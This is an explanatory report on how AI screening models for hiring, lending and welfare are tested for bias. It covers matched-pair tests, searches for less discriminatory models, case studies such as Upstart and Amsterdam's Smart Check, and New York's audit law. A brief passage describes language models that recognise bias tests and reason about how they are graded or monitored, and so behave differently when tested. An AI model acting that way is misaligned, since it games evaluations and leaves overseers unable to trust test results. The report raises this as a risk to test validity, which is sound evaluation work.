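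Most name-swap studies look at race and gender, because names reveal little about disability or age. Yet a review of field experiments by Lippens and colleagues (2023), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Testers can signal these traits in other ways. When Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards to a résumé, GPT-4 ranked it lower.

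#### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave better because something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them instead of only doing the task. OpenAI warns there that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests of whether the model follows instructions and respects security limits, so it is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides bias.

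Language models can easily recognise bias tests. BBQ's questions are public, and some name-swap studies reuse the names from the 2004 experiment, which many texts about discrimination mention. In a matched-pair test, the model usually sees only one version at a time, so it cannot compare the two, but it may still recognise the name or the style of the prompt. But Kondapally and colleagues found that some models showed more dialect bias when they saw both versions together, even though this made the test's purpose more obvious. The best precaution is to use real job descriptions and résumés with the deployer's own prompt, so that the test looks like ordinary work.

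#### Changes after testing

A test result can also go out of date quickly. In the study by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.1 points in 2023 and black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. An employer that tested the first version and always used the newest would have been relying on an outdated result within about two months.

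Sometimes a different model answers even though the version has not changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards redirect many questions about biology and cybersecurity to the company's Opus models. If an employer used Fable 5.2 to screen security engineers and a résumé triggered the safeguard, the score could come from a model the employer had never tested. A deployer can reduce these risks by staying on one version, recording which model produced each score, and rerunning its own matched pairs before switching to a new version.

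## Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a test reveals a gap between groups, the developer can look for another model that does the same job with a smaller gap. The search has a good chance of succeeding because many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. If such a model exists, it may determine the outcome of the third step of a disparate impact claim.

### How equally accurate models can differ

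The screening tool in the earlier example advanced 352 of 1,000 applicants. Suppose the developer retrains it with slightly different inputs, and the new model also advances 352.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced from group A (of 600) | 240 | 222 |
| Advanced from group B (of 400) | 112 | 130 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Qualified people advanced (of 460) | 308 | 306 |
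| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 804 | 800 |

The models could differ on as few as 36 people: 18 from group A who advance only under the first model, and 18 from group B who advance only under the second. If 13 of the 18 from group A and 11 of the 18 from group B are qualified, the first model is correct for 20 of the 36 people and the second for the other 16. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about 60% of the time, so we can't tell from these data which model is more accurate.

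Different models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call this "model multiplicity" in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Some of these models spread their mistakes more evenly between groups. The paper concludes that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, but it doesn't promise a large reduction. A model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute, and a developer cannot know in advance which changes will help or how much the search will cost.

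*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. In the example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, so a perfect model would advance those shares. The way to equalise the rates with the fewest mistakes would be to advance 40 unqualified people from group B, which means 40 mistakes in 1,000. The conflict is therefore unavoidable only above 96% accuracy, and the first model is 80.4% accurate. An equally accurate model with no gap in selection rates is mathematically possible, though the developer's inputs may not be good enough to build one.

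Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every large case. But a developer with full information about the population could quickly find a close approximation. Real developers have only samples, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they can do the same.

### Methods of searching

The simplest method is to drop or transform an input and retrain the model. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) give the example of a lender that uses gross income. Using gross income can put older applicants at a disadvantage because it ignores differences in tax, so the lender could give extra weight to untaxed income. Other inputs may act as proxies for the one removed, so a thorough search tries many combinations.

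A second method, reweighting, changes how much each past case counts in training. One common formula gives a person in group g with outcome y this weight:

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

In the example, each qualified person from group B would count as 1.15 people and each qualified person from group A as 0.92. Unqualified people would count as 0.90 in group B and 1.08 in group A. Both groups would then appear to be 46% qualified, so proxies for group membership would be less useful for prediction. This weighting makes sense if biased managers produced the difference in the records, but it teaches the model something false if the difference is real.

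A third method adds a fairness penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

Loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × (M_A − M_B)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's score for person i, yᵢ is the true outcome and ℓ measures how wrong the score is. M_A and M_B are the groups' average scores, and λ sets the weight given to the gap between them. Suppose one model has an average prediction loss of 0.450 and a gap of 0.10, while another has a loss of 0.455 and a gap of 0.04. With λ at 0, training selects the first. With λ at 1, the totals are 0.460 and 0.457, so training selects the second. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but not when using the finished model to score them.

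The penalty uses average scores because training works by small adjustments, and the impact ratio changes only when somebody crosses the cut-off. A smaller gap in average scores may therefore leave the impact ratio unchanged. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by counting actual decisions. They look for the model with the smallest gap whose error rates are no higher than the current model's, apart from a small allowance ε:

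minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people the lender rejects among those who would repay. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates. The method is slow, and Gillis and colleagues applied it only to linear models, which add up weighted inputs. But it can sometimes prove that no better linear model exists for the data.

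In adversarial training, the developer trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's scores. The developer also trains the first model to predict the outcome while making the group hard to predict from its scores. If the second model does no better than chance, the scores contain little information about group membership, though a stronger model might still find some.

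The last method is to train many models and plot each one's accuracy against its impact ratio. Suppose the developer in the example also trains a third model with 79.5% accuracy and a ratio of 0.81, and a fourth with 77% and 0.97. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so the developer can discard it. The other three form a frontier, along which models with higher ratios are less accurate. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on fair lending, a few firms build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Search methods at other firms vary widely.

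### Gains that disappear on new data

The more models a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one did well by chance on the data used to compare them. Laufer and colleagues describe an extreme case. Someone with both the developer's data and the records of later applicants could write a rule that is right about everyone in the developer's data and selects every later applicant. The rule would appear to have perfect accuracy and no gap between groups, but it would be useless. A complex model can overfit in the same way, though less obviously.

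Developers normally guard against this by testing on data they have held back. In a lawsuit, none may be left, because the plaintiff has already seen the data on later applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative model can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants, and should be more sceptical of an alternative that is much more complex than the original.

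Researchers tested a simple search on a public dataset often used to predict whether people earn over $50,000. They retrained a model 100 times on random resamples of the data, chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the chosen model's gap was about 1 percentage point smaller than the average of the 100, and its predictions were slightly better. With single decision trees, the gap shrank by 4.5 points with no significant loss in performance. With logistic regression, it shrank by 1.7 points, but performance fell. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, where the gap was already small, no improvement was significant.

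The random forest that looked fairest of the 100 on the second set was also the fairest on the third only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of starting model and three sets of conditions. They found a less discriminatory model every time, and the gains held on new data in 15 of the 18. In one audit, the false negative rates of people with short and long credit histories differed by 13.9 percentage points. The alternative model cut this gap to 3.3 points and made fewer false negative and false positive errors. Some other results look implausibly good. In the German data, which had about 200 people in the group being assessed, the original model rejected 36% of the good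 borrowers and a model with 56 inputs rejected none, probably because it had partly memorised their data.

Testing can also help a firm decide when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a search in which a firm trains another model only while the expected reduction in the gap between groups is large enough to justify it. A firm could use this reasoning to show that it had searched sufficiently, although somebody still has to decide what size of reduction justifies training another model.

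### Who decides whether a loss is acceptable

The second model in the example advances two fewer qualified people, so it might fail the strict "equally effective" standard. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three more lenient standards that lenders use:

- The alternative's performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's.
- It falls within the current model's confidence interval.
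- It is better than an earlier version that the lender was willing to use.

The second model passes the first two standards because the 0.4-point drop in its accuracy is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Whether it passes the third depends on the employer's previous tool.

The firm usually decides, because regulators have set no clear threshold. One person interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* complained of a lack of "concrete, crispy, guidance". The firm also chooses how to measure performance, and a demanding enough measure can rule out every alternative. Black and colleagues therefore want courts to make firms justify the measure as well as the model. They would also require firms to show that they had searched reasonably for alternatives, instead of leaving this to a plaintiff who may have neither the data nor the money.

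### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search concerns Upstart, an American company whose AI model assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected to its use of applicants' educational information. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes.

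Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age. But black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', which was the monitor's threshold for searching for a less discriminatory model. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs, adjusted the training settings, and concentrated on two of the resulting models.

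| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for black applicants | Higher (figure confidential) | At least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which it doesn't, so they are only a rough guide.

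To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary between sets of test data. This gave a range of 10 points either way, which should contain the average about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it launched its own model. Model 2 fell within this range, but Model 4 did not. In a separate experiment, another alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor treats this result cautiously because information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs.

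Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended the method instead of Model 2. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but refused this one. Upstart compares two models on the same sets of borrowers and measures the difference directly. It argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and that its business depends on lenders and investors trusting those predictions. The monitor replied that if an alternative must match the original exactly, firms will rarely or never adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing". But it accepted that a court might agree with Upstart.

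Upstart's method is better for finding out whether two models differ. If one set of borrowers is unusually hard to predict, both models will do worse on it, and comparing them directly removes that shared variation. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the company does. With Upstart's usual 15 rounds, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just pass. But the monitor was right that a significance test cannot show whether a real difference is large enough to matter. It would be better to agree in advance on the largest loss of profit or accuracy that the business could reasonably bear.

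Upstart later said it had begun using adversarial training to find alternatives, but only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well this worked.

### Whether the search is itself discrimination

If an employer chooses the second model in the example, 18 people from group A lose a place they would have had. If the groups are racial, those people could argue that the employer rejected the first model because of race. Their best precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003, New Haven tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates passed, and no black candidate scored high enough for any of the vacancies in either rank. The city discarded the results, and seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to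 four, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable.

Critics of searching can also cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. Black and colleagues reply that the case concerned the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which doesn't bind private companies directly. This answer is incomplete, because Title VII does bind private employers, and *Ricci* was a Title VII case. Their stronger reply is that the Court objected to using race to make decisions about individuals. A developer who compares models by their overall results does not treat any applicant differently because of race, and the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone.

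This defence is strong when a developer drops an input that adds little accuracy, and weaker when a fairness penalty pushes the model towards equal scores. Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

Timing matters too. New Haven's candidates had already studied for and taken the exam, and some had spent a lot of money preparing. The Court said that, before giving a test, employers may still consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who searches before release is therefore in a safer position than an employer who switches models after seeing who made the shortlist.

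A search might even supply the strong evidence that New Haven lacked. The city's exams gave 60% of the marks to the written part and 40% to the oral part. The city's defenders argued that a 30/70 split would have put some black candidates in contention, but the Court found no evidence that this would have been an equally valid way to choose officers. An employer would have that kind of evidence if tests on new applicants showed that two models were equally accurate and one had a much smaller gap.

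## How organisations run bias tests before release

Even after finding a model with a smaller gap, banks, hiring vendors and public bodies still have to decide whether to use it. Their procedures combine the tests described so far with reviews, approvals and records. The order of these steps matters because an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong label, can make every later test misleading.

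### The steps of a release procedure

A thorough procedure has seven steps, though organisations often merge or skip some of them.

| Step | Who does the work | Resulting document | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the people it affects | The manager who wants the model, with lawyers | Statement of purpose or impact assessment | Customers later use the model for something else |
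| Choose data, label and fairness measures | Data scientists and compliance staff | Test plan | The team picks its measures after seeing the results |
| Test on held-out data | Data scientists | Results by group | The data do not resemble future applicants |
| Review independently | Staff outside the project, or an outside firm | Validation or audit report | The reviewer reads the paperwork without rerunning the tests |
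| Run a trial without consequences | The deployer's recruiters or caseworkers | Trial report | The team changes the model afterwards and does not repeat the trial |
| Release or stop | A senior manager | Signed decision | Nobody agreed beforehand what result would stop the release |
| Monitor | The deployer, with the developer's help | Regular reports | The deployer has no data on protected groups |

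In a trial without consequences, the model scores real applications, but nobody acts on the scores. This tests the model with the deployer's own applicants and cut-off score. It cannot show how much staff will defer to the model once they see its recommendations.

The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose the employer in the earlier example will release its second model only if the impact ratio in the trial is at least 0.80. The model advances 37 of 100 people from group A and 33 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.89. This meets the pass mark, but with so few people, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.30. The employer should therefore set the size of the trial in advance, as well as the pass mark.

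### Banks: two separate reviews

American banks have some of the most formal procedures, known as model risk management. Regulators designed these mainly to stop banks losing money through faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It describes how a developer clearly states the model's purpose, then tests the model on data from outside the training sample and from a different period. Validators examine the design and compare predictions with actual outcomes, generally before the bank first uses the model. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models.

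The guidance calls good independent review "effective challenge". The reviewers need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed. Banks are supposed to validate vendors' models too, even when the vendor withholds its code or data.

A model can pass this kind of validation and still discriminate, because it may predict defaults accurately overall while rejecting one group far more often than another. In a separate fair lending review, compliance staff look for proxies among the inputs, compare groups' approval rates and search for alternative models, much as the monitor did at Upstart.

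Federal pressure to do either has weakened. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop requesting or reviewing banks' analyses of disparate impact, according to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025). Examiners still look for disparate treatment. Over the next two months, the regulators of other banks and of credit unions removed disparate impact from their manuals, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to OCC, FDIC, NCUA re Disparate Impact Liability*.

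The new model risk guidance is also voluntary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so a bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers has to work out its own controls. Alix (2025), in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, warns that ignoring disparate impact altogether could be a long-term mistake. One reason, noted in Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, is that state officials may enforce their own fair lending laws.

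### Hiring vendors: tests on other people's applicants

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes how the company builds and tests its AI-scored video interviews and games. Its psychologists first analyse the job with the customer and choose which of 19 competencies to measure, such as communication or adaptability. The labels come from earlier recorded answers, each scored by two or three trained raters. Before a customer uses a model on real candidates, HireVue tests it on past applicants, using the four-fifths rule, the standardised mean difference and Fisher's exact test. If one ethnic group does significantly worse, the developers look for inputs closely related to ethnicity that add little accuracy, and adjust them. A model must pass all the adverse impact tests before release.

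This is a clear stopping rule, but the choice of label limits what the tests can show. HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the models' scores and the experts' ratings, so the scores account for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.69² = 0.48). This is evidence that the software imitates trained interviewers fairly well, but not that either can identify people who will do the job well.

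The review is also less independent than the one the bank guidance describes. At HireVue, the psychologist on a project and the data scientist who builds its models are responsible for making sure there is no significant adverse impact. The company also commissions outside audits. One, by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". However, SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that this older audit examined one typical use, hiring people early in their careers, and was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms.

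After release, HireVue depends on its customers for data on candidates' protected traits. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* says only that monitoring "may include" adverse impact analysis if the employer supplies the data. Customers can also change how much each competency counts, which may change the impact ratio.

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports an outside analysis of Spotlight, a tool that grades applicants from A to D on how well they match a job. The consultancy Secretariat analysed data on people who applied for Workday's own jobs in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026, and found no evidence of disparate impact. It included only the five job profiles with the most applications, and only where each group had enough applicants to compare. It left out people who had not given their race or gender.

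Those exclusions are reasonable for a statistical test, but they limit where the result applies. Workday cautions that outcomes may differ with other jobs, applicants and settings, and its *Trust by Design* stresses that customers control how they use its AI. A hospital hiring nurses would learn little from the analysis about its own impact ratio.

Buyers also need to check what an auditor did. For its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), BABL AI reviewed the vendor Harver's "bias testing assertions" and the documents supporting them. Such a review can expose careless testing, but it relies on the vendor's choice of tests. The consultancy DCI based another audit on data from several employers. Pooling data gives larger samples but can hide a disparity at one employer.

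### What NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Vendors often cite two general standards for managing AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its first version, from 2023, divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible.
- **Map:** describe the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could harm.
- **Measure:** test for those harms, including unfair bias, and document the results.
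- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and keep watching them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct problems. Unlike NIST's framework, it was written so that outside firms can certify that organisations meet it.

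Workday (2025) announced in June that Schellman had certified its AI governance programme under ISO/IEC 42001. It also said that Coalfire had evaluated its AI processes and independently attested that it follows NIST's framework.

Neither standard sets a maximum gap between groups. A vendor whose screener has an impact ratio of 0.70 could hold the same certificate as one whose screener has a ratio of 0.95, provided the first vendor had found the gap, recorded it and followed its own rules for dealing with it. A certificate does suggest that test records exist and that somebody is responsible for them, so a buyer should ask for the records.

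### Public bodies: assessments that the public can read

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess automated systems before launch. A department must answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, publish the result, and set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias. In the directive's 2023 text, a level 3 system needs approval from the head of the department, and a level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring.

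Systems at level 2 or above also need a review by outside experts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels 2 and 3 and at least two at level 4, and suggests allowing one to three months. The department must publish the review, or a summary of it, before launch. The model risk guidance doesn't require banks to publish their validators' findings, so a rejected borrower may never see them.

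The Canadian procedure also has weaknesses. The department that wants the system answers the questionnaire and chooses the reviewers, who assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Neither the directive nor the bank guidance specifies how large a gap between groups should stop a launch.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud is the best-documented case of a public body following nearly all these steps. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the figures in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials made their decisions.

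In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, as a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud emerged, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately and save €2.4 million a year.

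#### The first model

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The training data were a poor match for the task. More than half of the people in them were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

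The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because a tester only has to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, the tester would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong.

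The city then ran a trial without consequences. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the people it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures:

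| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data deserved investigation. Because these rates differ, the measures were bound to conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

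The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them with software. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

#### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western nationals who had deserved investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to everyone else. The retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But flags against Dutch applicants became even more likely to be mistaken than flags against others. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people also widened, which the city missed because it had not tested for bias related to parenthood.

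The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, yet still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

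Between June and August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications and investigated the people it flagged. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people, so both biases had reversed. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

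The two accounts disagree about the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, which would have made a direct comparison impossible, while the Pulitzer Center says caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

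#### What went wrong

Investigations probably rose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, given that more than half of the people in the model's training files deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the cut-off.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the z statistic would be about 1.4, which is not significant. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be about 2.1, just above the usual threshold for significance.

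People involved drew different conclusions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start because the state should not use data on people's past to predict their behaviour. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that stopping was not neutral either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

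The model was not finding errors better than caseworkers, so there was little benefit to justify further risk to applicants, although Berkers is right that the city never showed its old process to be fairer. The more avoidable mistake came earlier, when the city moved from reweighting to a live pilot. A second trial on new applications, without consequences for applicants, might have revealed the reversal before it led to anyone being investigated. De Zwart's objection would apply whatever the tests showed, even if the error rate had been perfectly even.

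#### A British model that stayed in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to select requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud checks by staff. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group with how often staff then refused the payment. The model referred people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but a smaller share of those referrals led to a refusal. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although an equal share of referrals in each group led to a refusal. The department decided to keep using the model while retraining it.

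The department had stronger reasons than Amsterdam to continue. Its model was about three times as good as random selection at finding high-risk requests, and legitimate claimants whom it flagged typically waited only one extra day. But the department's conclusion that there was "minimal concern of discrimination" is broader than its evidence, because age was the only protected trait it could test. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, accepted assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but this does not rule out proxies for nationality.

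### How many organisations test, and what stops them

HireVue (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 HR leaders and employees and found that the share of HR professionals using AI rose from 58% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. There seems to be no comparable figure for how many of them test it for bias. Among public bodies, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

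Practitioners describe missing data as one obstacle to testing. DWP asks claimants about traits such as ethnicity, but answering is optional, and it tests for disparities only when at least 70% have answered. Fewer than 70% of the people its model flagged had done so. HireVue has the same problem when its customers do not share candidates' data. Another obstacle, for lenders, is the lack of clear guidance on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

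Outside pressure can push organisations to be more open about their bias tests. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) committed to publishing its bias analysis after a parliamentary committee criticised it for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning.

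## Laws that require bias tests, and how the audits have gone

Most discrimination laws forbid unfair results without requiring anyone to look for them, and few private companies face the parliamentary scrutiny that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did. New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Colorado later passed a broader law but repealed it before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed its own requirements.

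### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the latest results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

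The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. An audit would therefore reveal the earlier tool's treatment of black women, which showed up only when the tester combined race and sex. The summary lists each group's size, selection rate (or, for tools that score people, the share scoring above the median) and impact ratio.

The audit leaves out some traits and some people:

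- **Age and disability.** The law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity.
- **People who did not give their sex or race.** The city's guidance forbids auditors to estimate these from names or addresses, so the summary reports only how many people are missing.
- **Small groups.** The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The last exclusion depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people and advances 40% of every group except Native Americans, of whom it advances 38 out of 190 (20%). Their impact ratio is 0.50, and the gap is more than five times its standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. But 190 people are less than 2% of 10,000, so the auditor can omit the ratio. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

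*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this. The rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating it. A rejected applicant could, however, cite the figure in a claim under Title VII.

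### Why most employers have posted nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

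Employers can stay outside the definition fairly easily. An employer that gives equal weight to an AI score, years of experience and a skills test can argue that it needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh any other criterion. But if nearly all the applicants have similar experience and test results, the AI score will decide who advances. The definition also barely reflects how people respond to recommendations. In the University of Washington experiment, participants were free to ignore the AI's recommendations but mostly followed them.

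Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 20 of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 20 of the other 80 employers post an audit, but only one of the 20 with low ratios does, then 95% of the published audits show ratios of at least 0.8, although only 80% of the tools reach that level. Published audits are therefore poor evidence of how hiring tools perform in general.

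### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

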